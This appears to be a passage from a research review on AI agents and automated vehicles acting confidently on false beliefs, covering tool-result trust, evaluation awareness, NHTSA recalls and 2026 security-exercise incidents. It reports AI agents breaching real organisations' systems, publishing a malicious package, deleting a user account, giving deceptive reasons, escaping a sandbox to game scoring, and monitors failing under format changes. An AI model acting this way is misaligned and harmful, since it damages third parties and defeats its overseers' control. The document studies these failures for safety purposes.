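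A model's stated confidence can also differ from other signs of its uncertainty. Before training, the probabilities that Hathidara's model assigned to the words it wrote predicted success better than its stated confidence did. After training, stated confidence was the better predictor, and in two of the three settings the word probabilities were higher in failed attempts than in successful ones. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predicted success in programming and database tasks from the internal activity of three small models. This worked better than measures based on the models' outputs. An agent's stated confidence may therefore leave out information present in its internal activity.

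*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) points out that existing methods typically measure confidence at the final action. Checking only that step can also miss earlier misreadings. An agent that misread a file name at step 3 may be right to be confident at step 40 that it deleted the file it meant to delete, even though that was the wrong file.

### Invented page elements

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that tried to use nonexistent parts of web pages. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same small model that Hathidara trained, on live websites and gave it a list of the available actions at each step. Of the 2,071 actions it wrote, 32.6% were not on the list. When asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on CarMax, for example, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't listed, although it could have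 clicked a "Shop" link. It most often made up controls with names such as "Search", "Explore" or "Find".

The model had an accurate list, so missing information does not explain these errors. It seems to have acted on a plan that works on many websites but not on the one it was using. When the researchers deleted a valid action that the model had chosen, it made up an action in 38% of cases. Robot arms made a similar mistake when they closed their grippers where a bottle had been.

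The agent also relied on its record of earlier steps. In about half of the valid steps, it had used the same page element before, and it could usually still name that element after the researchers scrambled its internal representation of the current list. If the page had since changed, relying on the record could lead the agent to try to use an element that was no longer there.

An action that refers to a missing button will usually just fail. A button that exists but does something unexpected is more dangerous, and this experiment did not test that case. It also did not measure stated confidence or include the largest models, but Aghzal and colleagues cite their earlier finding that frontier models also invent page elements when they can only click, scroll, type or hover.

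A simple classifier that read the network's internal activity could partly predict whether the model would invent an action before it wrote anything. The classifier ranked an invented action above a valid one 80% of the time. Its performance dropped substantially when the researchers changed the list's text format, even though the available actions were the same. A harmless-looking change in how developers present the page can therefore cause this kind of monitor to fail.

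### Wrong results from tools

Yang and colleagues gave 14 models wrong results from three tools: a web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program that did arithmetic. They recorded how often the wrong content appeared in the agent's answer. They looked separately at questions the model could answer correctly without the tool. The table gives averages for the more plausible errors.

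| Tool | Wrong content adopted | Adopted where the model alone was right |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summaries | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Arithmetic | 35.5% | 33.5% |

In a smaller test, four larger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) adopted roughly half of the plausible but wrong search results. On questions they could answer without the search results, they adopted the wrong ones 33–40% of the time.

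Some of this trust is reasonable. An agent whose knowledge stops at a certain date should believe a search result over its memory when a government has changed. But trusting search results also exposes the agent to false ones, and it often can't tell from the text alone whether the result is false or its memory is outdated. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, a fact that can't go out of date, but several switched to Albert II after reading altered search results. Some altered results gave unrelated answers, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, and the agents adopted unrelated answers 12.6% of the time.

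In the arithmetic test, six models adopted 40.2% of wrong results when they came from the tool, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same results. The agents' access to tools also differed between the two conditions, so the gap may not be due to the source alone.

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that agents given persistently misleading feedback could do worse than the same agents given no feedback.

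### When a simulator's error matters

An agent that distrusted every imperfect source would also make mistakes. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell when a simulator's error should change a decision. The simulator predicts how quickly a computer system that runs language models will respond. The models being tested had to choose the fastest of four designs for a given workload.

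The researchers introduced one flaw at a time into the simulator, such as ignoring that several data transfers share a network connection. They found pairs of workloads for which the flawed simulator recommended the same design. An unaltered version confirmed the recommendation for one workload ("upheld") and favoured another design for the other ("overturned"). A language model that always followed the flawed simulator would therefore be right only on the upheld problems. The language models could read the simulator's code and a description of the real system, but nobody told them that the simulator was flawed. After they had chosen a design, the researchers asked them in a second turn to review their choice and name the flaw, if any, that they thought mattered.

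Thirteen models each attempted 29 pairs of problems, three times per problem. The table gives final results for seven of the models, with the share of responses that identified the flaw.

| Model | Upheld, correct | Overturned, correct | Identified the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79% | 93% | 98% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77% | 56% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82% | 45% | 52% |
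| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 39% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 94% | 37% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99% | 0% | 10% |

With the correct simulator, 12 of the 13 models chose the right design at least 97% of the time. Their errors on overturned problems therefore came mostly from accepting flawed evidence, not from misreading the results. The two strongest models largely avoided this mistake, and their remaining errors came mostly from rejecting sound recommendations.

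The request for a review helped somewhat. Averaged over the 11 other models, accuracy rose from 11% to 25% on overturned problems and fell from 95% to 92% on upheld ones. A more specific instruction caused a larger drop on upheld problems. When Hwang and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol at the start to check the simulator's code against the system description, it solved 59 of 87 overturned problems, up from 34, but only 60 of 87 upheld ones, down from 76. As with the search for bugs, some of the improvement came from a general increase in doubt.

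SIRIS covers one kind of computer system and seven deliberately introduced flaws. The mistakes would have slowed a system but not endangered anyone, and Hwang and colleagues did not record the models' confidence.

### Failing to notice and failing to act on what was noticed

An agent can keep a wrong belief because it overlooks the evidence against it, or it can mention that evidence and act on the belief anyway. Only the first is clearly a confident error as defined so far, because an agent that has written down a good reason for doubt has shown some sign of doubt.

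The SIRIS counts separate failures to notice a flaw from failures to respond to it correctly. The 13 models failed 722 of 1,131 attempts at overturned problems. In about 70% of those failures, the response did not identify the flaw. In another 26%, it identified the flaw but kept the simulator's recommendation, and in the remaining 4% it identified the flaw but chose a different wrong design. Failing to notice was therefore more common, although the review asked only for flaws that the model considered important, so a model may have noticed a flaw and left it out.

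The proportions were very different in the tests with wrong tool results. The next table shows how often the model's reasoning mentioned a conflict in runs where it adopted the wrong result.

| Models | Arithmetic | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen models, full reasoning | 88% and 96% | 50% and 59% |
| Two Gemini models, summaries only | 60% and 67% | 18% and 63% |
| Two small GPT models, summaries only | 4% and 14% | 9% and 15% |

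The correct arithmetic result also appeared in 64–73% of the runs in which the Qwen models gave the wrong one. Yet across the search and arithmetic tests, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted wrong content included a warning to the user. The low GPT figures are hard to interpret because a summary can omit doubts present in the full reasoning.

In three models, a classifier using the model's internal activity could distinguish wrong arithmetic results from right ones almost perfectly after the tool had returned them. This shows that the network held information about the error, but not that the information influenced its choice.

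In *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), agents assigned work in a simulated company on behalf of employees, two of whom privately refused to work with a colleague. Of 135 agents that pursued this wish and were built on openly available models, 107 gave false or misleading reasons for it. In their reasoning, they frequently acknowledged evidence against a claim and still concluded that the claim was not false. Better perception alone would not have removed the false claims, because they served the agents' task.

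An agent that overlooks a conflict needs an external safeguard. But if the agent writes the conflict down, a program that reads its reasoning could stop it, as long as the reasoning is available and complete.

### Whether shift caused these errors

Calling an input out-of-distribution requires knowing what the training data contained, which most developers do not publish. A website or task may be more or less common in that data than it seems. Distributional shift is therefore a plausible but untested interpretation of most of the failures described here.

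Publication dates partly solve the problem, because they can show that a paper was absent from training. Yang and colleagues included scientific papers published after every tested model's training data ended, and agents adopted false claims about these more often than about older papers. This fits the idea that agents are easier to mislead when they lack knowledge, but it does not show whether the agents were confident. Controlled changes also help. When Aghzal and colleagues removed one action from a list and the agent invented another, the removal caused the error, whether or not the new list counts as out-of-distribution.

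The other gap is in how the experiments measured confidence. Kaddour and colleagues measured it without letting it affect any action, while the tests of web pages, tools and simulators recorded actions but not the agent's confidence at the moment of the error. Hathidara's agent stated its confidence as it acted, but the experiment recorded only whether each attempt succeeded, not whether the agent had misread something. Even when a model states its confidence at the right moment, it does so as additional text, which need not affect the action unless other software uses it to block or allow that action.

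### Beliefs about whether a setting is real

An agent that mistakes a real system for a simulation could do serious harm while judging its actions harmless. Most research on this subject instead concerns models that may behave better when they recognise a test than they would in use.

Models can often tell tests from real use. The review *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which frontier models sorted transcripts into tests and real use better than chance but worse than a simple human baseline. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of six open models differed between test prompts and real-use prompts. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, attributes the ability mainly to training on instructions and less to model size.

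The cues that a setting is artificial are often superficial. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) distinguishes the format of a question, such as multiple choice, from recognition of a well-known test, and reports that larger models depend more on context. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents looking after a simulated crew inferred that the setting was artificial from clocks that started at zero, placeholder names and two readings with the same time stamp. After the researchers corrected these and other faults, the agents stopped mentioning a simulation in their reports, though they may still have treated the setting as artificial.

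Telling a model that it is in real use has a limited effect. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this still estimated a 15–55% probability that they were being tested. Text written in the style of an AI researcher raised the estimate. These models were in fact being tested, but an engineer who writes in the same style about a real system might also raise a model's estimate.

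*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that signs that GPT-5.2 suspected it was being tested were roughly 100 to 1,000 times as common in traditional safety tests as in real traffic. This is some evidence that the model rarely mistakes ordinary conversations for tests, but the figure may not hold for agents working on systems that look like exercises.

When an agent believes it is being tested, the effect on its behavior depends on what it thinks the test requires. *SayDo* (2026) put language models in control of simulated robots and gave them hazardous tasks. Where reasoning was visible, the models suspected a test in 19% of episodes with a single exchange and 6% of those in which they acted repeatedly on new camera images. They rarely remarked that the surroundings were simulated, although the images did not look like photographs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash,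 which accounted for most of the suspicions, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. But in one episode, a model reasoned that the setting was a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, then guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done", and poured.

An agent that suspects it is being evaluated can become more careful because it expects to be judged, but one that believes nothing around it is real could become less careful because it expects no one to be hurt. These experiments mostly measure whether agents suspect a test, and in all the simulated settings, an agent that believed its surroundings were artificial was correct. To study the dangerous mistake directly, researchers would have to let an agent act on a real system that it takes for a simulation. The closest evidence comes from the security breaches of 2026, in which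 agents made this mistake without anyone having planned it.

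## Crash investigations and recalls of automated vehicles

Automated cars use learned perception to drive on public roads, and some of their mistakes have injured or killed people. The main public records of these mistakes are crash investigations and recall reports.

### What investigators can see

Two US agencies produced many of the records discussed here. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and investigates suspected defects. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the causes of accidents and recommends changes. Other records are recall reports, which companies file with NHTSA when they decide that a product has a safety defect. If the company owns the cars and updates them remotely, a recall usually means a software update and a public notice.

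Modern cars record plenty of evidence about a crash. In a 2026 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asked for crash recorder data, logs from the cars' internal networks, video, and renderings of the path the software had planned. Such records can show which objects the software was tracking, when it braked, and what warnings it gave the driver.

Companies seldom publish the probability that the software assigned to its judgement, or the data it was trained on. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, left the recall form's field for the cause of the defect empty in all four recall reports discussed below, although some describe the cause under another heading. Evidence of confidence is therefore mostly behavioural, such as the car not slowing down or requesting help. This is weak evidence, because a car, like the robot arms, can appear confident even when its software has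 not assigned a high probability to its judgement.

### Tesla's driver-assistance system in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving system (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human driver must supervise it. In mid-2021, Tesla began replacing a combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone. It also introduced a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

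NHTSA opened an inquiry into this monitor on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes. It closed the first stage on 18 March 2026 with a summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and estimated that 2.4 million cars had the system.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the monitor either did not detect that glare, dust or similar conditions had impaired the cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. In each of the crashes that NHTSA learned of from Tesla's answers, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

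The fatal crash took place on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time, which does not mean it would have prevented them.

There may have been more than nine such crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from uniformly identifying them all, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

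Of the vehicle cases, this one comes closest to the failure of a safety check that Amodei and colleagues warned about in 2016. FSD relies on cameras alone. If the monitor judges visibility from the same images, conditions that keep the driving software from detecting a car may also keep the monitor from detecting the poor visibility. The human driver was the last safeguard, but NHTSA wrote in its letter that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known they needed to intervene.

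The case is weaker evidence about distributional shift. NHTSA describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common, so Tesla's training data may contain many examples of them. Glare also removes information from an image, however familiar the system is with glare. A well-designed system should become less confident when this happens. The vision-language models that Ferdous tested on very dark photographs did not, and FSD may have failed in the same way, but NHTSA has not published confidence figures that would show whether it did.

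### What NHTSA has asked Tesla

The March decision moved the inquiry to a second stage, an engineering analysis. On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests for information, with answers due by 12 August. The agency still referred to an "alleged defect" in the letter, so it had not yet concluded that there was one.

Several of the requests ask for exactly the information that is missing from most crash records:

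- the confidence value at which the software triggers each alert to the driver;
- the size of the datasets behind two versions of the failsafe, and the number of examples that contain fog, glare or dust;
- how often each version raised a correct alarm, raised a false one, or missed a problem;
- the time between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it, and an alert;
- any poor-visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise.

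With these answers, investigators could begin to separate the possible causes. If the training data contained almost no airborne dust, a crash in dust would look like a failure on unfamiliar input. If the data contained thousands of examples of dust, and the monitor's confidence that something was wrong stayed just below the alert threshold, the threshold would be the more likely fault.

NHTSA also asked what Tesla had given up to reduce false alarms. Drivers dislike a car that brakes for no reason, so a developer may require stronger evidence of poor visibility before the car reacts. The monitor then misses more real problems. The agency also wants to know why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Even if a monitor detects a problem, it can fail to prevent a crash if the driver does not notice the warning.

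Tesla can file redacted public versions of its answers to NHTSA and ask the agency to keep the full versions confidential. Outside researchers may therefore never see the confidence thresholds or the training data, even if the agency does.

### Construction zones and flood water

Two Waymo recalls in 2026 show why it matters which stage of the agent loop failed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 cars that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. In Phoenix, this happened once on 11 April and five more times on 19 April. The cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned work zones.

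Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognized and responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating its software on 16 June and began returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

According to the report, the software in the Bay Area events may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway, or both. Only the first is clearly a misperception. In the second, the software could have recognised the cones correctly but given them lower priority than, say, a vehicle stopped ahead. The report does not state how many of the seven events had each cause.

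Waymo's remedy improves the car's recognition of construction zones and gives them higher priority. It also makes the car slow down when it detects that it may be in one, so it can respond even when the detection is uncertain.

The other recall concerns a single event on 20 April 2026. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car came upon a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, but continued at reduced speed. The recall covered 3,791 cars, and Waymo narrowed the conditions in which they could operate as an interim remedy.

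The car identified the danger but responded to it wrongly. Better-calibrated perception would not have helped if the planner still slowed down for possible deep water instead of stopping. Misperception could have contributed if, for example, the software had estimated a 5% chance of deep water when the true chance was 60%. Waymo published no such estimate, and its description of the defect mentions only the response.

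### Two collisions with one towed truck

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a Waymo car hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards. Insurance Journal (2024), citing the recall filing, reported that the tow truck was driving straight along a shared turning lane while the pickup stuck out at an angle into the next lane. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo car carried passengers, nobody was hurt and the damage was minor.

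Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes both collisions to a wrong prediction of where the pickup would go. The pickup pointed in one direction and persistently moved in another. The software evidently detected the pickup, because it predicted a path for it, so the error was in understanding the situation rather than sensing it.

This is the most plausible case of distributional shift among the recalls. Trucks that travel backwards at an angle must be rare in recordings of ordinary traffic, and the rule that vehicles go roughly where they point, which works for nearly all of them, gives the wrong answer here. The second collision makes it less likely that the first was bad luck, and shows how copies of one model can share an error. Still, Waymo has not disclosed how many towed vehicles its training data contained or what probability the software assigned to its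 prediction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* leaves the field for the cause blank.

Waymo began installing a fix nine days after the collisions and finished updating the fleet by 12 January 2024. When it announced the recall in February, its vehicles had driven more than 10 million miles without a human driver.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

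According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software "inaccurately characterized the collision as a lateral collision", or side impact. Its collision detection subsystem determined the car's response based on the type and severity of the impact. Pulling out of traffic can be sensible after a minor side impact, but this car should have stayed still because a person was under it.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines in the investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The table lists the main events, timed in seconds from the Cruise car's impact.

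| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The software predicts that the pedestrian will cross the Cruise car's lane; the car keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the pedestrian and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but the software does not consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −2.0 | The Cruise software drops its track of her, then recovers it only intermittently |
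| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | A spinning wheel triggers a mode that slows the car to a stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The pullover fits the pattern of the power-grid scenario well. The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over.

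The car's sensor data included evidence against the judgement. The pedestrian was largely hidden from the lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The car finally stopped because a wheel spun against her body, which the software treated as a fault in the car's ability to move, still without recognising that a person was there. The car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. The check on wheel speed limited the harm because it did not depend on how the software had interpreted the collision.

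The pullover was also a fallback action, but it failed one of the conditions for safety given earlier, because the mistaken judgement selected it.

Analysts disagree about how far the car should have anticipated the first collision. Carrier Management (2024) reported that Exponent, the engineering firm behind the technical report, found the Cruise car could not have predicted the accident. Koopman points to the predicted paths 4.8 seconds before the impact, and notes that the car would not have hit the pedestrian if it had braked as soon as she entered the lane. He also objects that the car more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its own lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone in time. That prediction was correct, but he argues that it left the car going faster towards someone still in the crosswalk.

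The recall addressed only the car's behaviour after a collision. NHTSA had opened a wider inquiry into whether Cruise cars were careful enough around pedestrians, after two reported crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

The published records do not include the probability that the software assigned to a side impact, and the subsystem may have used fixed rules that produced no probability, so "confident" here describes how the car acted. Misjudging the collision is an established cause of the dragging, but not the only one, because a mapping error also contributed to the decision to move.

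The fatal crash of an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018 involved a different kind of error, in which the software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian as the car approached her. A monitor can detect such changes as a sign of uncertainty, and a cautious system could slow down until the label settles. This kind of monitor would miss a wrong label that stayed the same. Both kinds of error occurred within a few seconds in the Cruise crash, where tracking was unstable before the impact and the software made a definite but false classification after it.

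### Whether correcting known cases is enough

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly failed to stay stopped. NHTSA found that in the Atlanta incident that led to a federal inquiry, a car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm.

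Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to a software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Waymo designs its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

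Like the grid agent, the car took an action meant to help in a situation that did not exist. But school buses had not changed, and cars with the earlier software had not shown this behaviour. The new prediction method changed the information that reached the rest of the software. This is not evidence that unfamiliar surroundings caused the error, although it could be called a shift inside the system. It is also unclear from Waymo's wording, that the car "may be impeding" the bus, whether the software acted with high or low confidence.

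Waymo updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. The new software no longer prioritised moving out of the way over staying still for a school bus. The report lists 12 traffic citations linked to the earlier behaviour and no collisions. The description reads more like a change of priorities than retraining on new examples, though Waymo does not specify which.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the Austin school district had told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after the update. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier remedy was adequate. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents the agency had identified occurred after the remedy was complete.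 Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them happened after it. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, while the period since then was almost a year. To use invented figures, if there were 20 incidents in the first two months and 30 in the next twelve, 60% would have come after the fix, although the monthly number fell from 10 to 2.5. The fix evidently did not end the incidents, but judging how much it reduced them would require their dates and the number of school buses the cars met in each period.

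Retraining on the earlier incidents would not have removed the cause of a later one, which was a remote assistance agent's mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms.

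The car stopped and asked a person for help, as the safety literature recommends for an agent in doubt, but the person answered incorrectly. This was not a confident error by the software, although it is unclear why the software needed help to recognise a bus with flashing lights in daylight. The NTSB calls its findings preliminary and has not determined the probable cause.

Few facts about the cause have been established. Waymo has explained the incidents before the update, and the NTSB has described the sequence of events in one incident after it. NHTSA has not explained the rest. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that one purpose of the new query is to identify the causes of the later incidents.

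Several cases suggest that correcting a known failure does not prevent similar ones. Waymo's measures after the Phoenix closures did not prevent the events in the Bay Area, and Tesla expected its update to affect only a third of the crashes that NHTSA had counted. KataGo's developers had a similar experience with the ring attack. The absence of reports also does not prove that a fix worked. Cruise wrote that a car running its updated software would have stayed still in the October crash, but this claim covers only one scenario, which the engineers already knew.

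### Crash rates and what selected cases leave out

These cases come from a large amount of driving. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week that autumn, according to NHTSA. Waymo reports that its cars are safer than human drivers. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes its claim of twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. When Waymo announced the earlier towed-truck recall, it cited its own research, which found that its cars had significantly fewer injury-causing crashes and police-reported crashes than human drivers in the same cities.

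These are a company's claims about its own product, and a fair comparison also has to match the roads, weather and times of day. Even if the claims are correct, a low crash rate does not contradict anything in the recall reports. A crash rate measures total harm, which makes it a good basis for deciding whether the cars make roads safer, but it does not separate that harm by cause. If human drivers would have caused 120 injuries over some distance and automated cars caused 10, confident misperception could have caused all 10 or none of them.

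The number of miles driven is also a poor measure of exposure to a particular danger. Waymo's 12 school-bus citations fell within roughly nine weeks of driving with the faulty software, or about 18 million miles at two million a week. That is one citation per 1.5 million miles, but most of those miles contained no stopped school bus. The citations would represent one in every 30 encounters if a car met a stopped school bus every 50,000 miles, or one in 300 if it met one every 5,000 miles. The true failure rate would be higher in either case, because not every violation led to a citation.

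Axios reported that Waymo believed its update had made its cars better than human drivers in encounters with school buses. Its safety board considered how often people pass school buses illegally, but the recall report gives neither that rate nor Waymo's own. In the January incident, five other vehicles passed the same bus. People break the rule too, but one incident is weak evidence of how often they or Waymo's cars do so.

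A failure can be too rare to appear in testing and still recur regularly in a large fleet. Cruise estimated that its post-crash software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet driving two million miles a week would then average one every 5 to 50 weeks. If the true rate were one in 10 million miles, a company that drove 10 million miles would still have a 37% chance of never encountering the problem.

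The cases in this section are also a biased sample. NHTSA learns of failures mainly through crashes, witness videos and company reports, and it opens inquiries into the events that seem most serious. Confident misjudgements that do no damage mostly go unrecorded, as do drives on which a safeguard worked.

Crashes alone don't show how often a visibility monitor works. Suppose that cars with such a monitor make 10,000 trips through thick dust or glare, and that nine trips end in a crash after the monitor fails to warn the driver in time. Investigators would have the same nine crashes whether the monitor had failed on 100 of the trips or on 9,000, although it would have worked 99% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for the mileage in fog or glare. The agency also requested the monitor's counts of correct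 alarms and missed problems, which could help narrow the range of possible success rates if Tesla collected them in conditions like those on the road.

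## Incident reports on software agents acting on false beliefs

Unlike crash investigators, developers who investigate a software agent can return the model to the point just before a harmful act, change one line of its input and run it again. They also have the reasoning the model wrote at the time. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, did this with agents that had attacked real targets during security tests.

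### Six runs out of 141,006

The three incidents described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (published 30 July 2026) each began as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. The exercises measure a model's capabilities, so Anthropic runs them without the safeguards included in its released models.

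The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. It set no limits on where they could look for the flag. But the machines were connected to the internet, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of a total of three real organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed. The resulting figure, about one in 23,500 runs, does not measure how often models make this mistake, because most runs may have had no open connection, or an intended target that was easy to reach. Anthropic did not publish how many runs fell into either group.

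In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Investigators at METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, attributed the attack mainly to the agents' efforts to learn how their test was scored, not to a mistaken belief.

### Three responses to signs that a target was real

Claude Opus 4.7 was the agent in four of the six runs. Its fictional target shared a name with a real company, and it found that company's website when it made no progress on the exercise. In all four runs it eventually recognised in its reasoning that the company's system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data.

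Anthropic reported in September that the model also deleted a user's account in one of these runs. The model had already noted that the site had 433 real users, but it was still trying to work out which of their names was the flag.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, the model had written in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then argued that the internet it had reached was simulated. It did not recognise the genuine authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, and it treated the 2026 date on the systems as proof that someone had staged them. When automated scanners began installing the package,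 it assumed they were scripted actors in the exercise.

The third model, an unnamed internal research model, lost contact with its intended target and looked for others. It tested whether the internet it could reach was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. It then broke into one company's application, but stopped after noticing that the system belonged to a real company with no connection to the exercise.

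This was the newest of the three models and the only one that recognised a real target and stopped. Anthropic wrote that the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding better, but warned that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. The models had different tasks and came across different evidence, and two of them ran only once.

### Two explanations of the false belief

The argument from the date looks like distributional shift. A model whose training data end in 2025 will have seen 2026 mostly in forecasts, fiction and invented examples. If it learns to treat that date as a sign that something is made up, it will be wrong on every real computer it uses in 2026. The research model also considered that it might be in a replica of the world with the date set in the future. In simulated tests that Anthropic ran afterwards, one model reasoned that certificates on the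 real internet would be dated 2025.

Training may also affect how readily a model suspects a simulation in the first place. Many of the settings in which Anthropic trains its models are simulated, and the company thinks that this may bias them towards concluding that they are in one whenever they are uncertain. That would be a case of label shift. Suppose, with invented figures, that 99% of a model's training settings were simulated, and that it now finds evidence 50 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. If it reasons from the training frequencies, it puts the chance that the internet is real at

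$$\frac{0.01 \times 50}{0.01 \times 50 + 0.99 \times 1} = 0.34.$$

If half the settings it meets in use are real, the right answer is 98%.

The other, simpler explanation is that the prompt was false. A model that trusted it would have started with the wrong belief no matter how well its training matched the present. Realistic details did not settle whether the task was an exercise, since designers of security exercises include them on purpose. In its July report, Anthropic called the models' belief arguably reasonable and judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) still took this view after Anthropic had published its longer analysis, and described a problem with the supply of test environments rather than four independent model failures.

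Both explanations could be true. The prompt could have supplied the belief, and habits from training could have kept it in place as contrary evidence arrived. But if the operational explanation is right, other capable models given the same prompt and evidence would have acted similarly, and Anthropic was able to test that.

### What the replays changed

On 9 September Anthropic withdrew part of its July account. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said they believed. It now described the models as reckless and as biased in their reasoning, favouring whatever reading of the evidence let the task continue. It also released the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so outside researchers can check the analysis of that incident.

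Anthropic gave nine models the Mythos 5 transcript up to the point where the model committed itself to publishing the package, and had each take the next step. Mythos 5 declined to proceed about 23% of the time. Each of the other eight, including some older ones, declined more than half the time, and two always did. All nine had the same false prompt and the same evidence, so the prompt alone cannot explain what Mythos 5 did. However, the other models were continuing Mythos 5's work rather than their own, and only for one step. No model was the safest in every case. Opus 5 always declined here, but almost never did at the point where the research model turned to neighbouring machines on the network.

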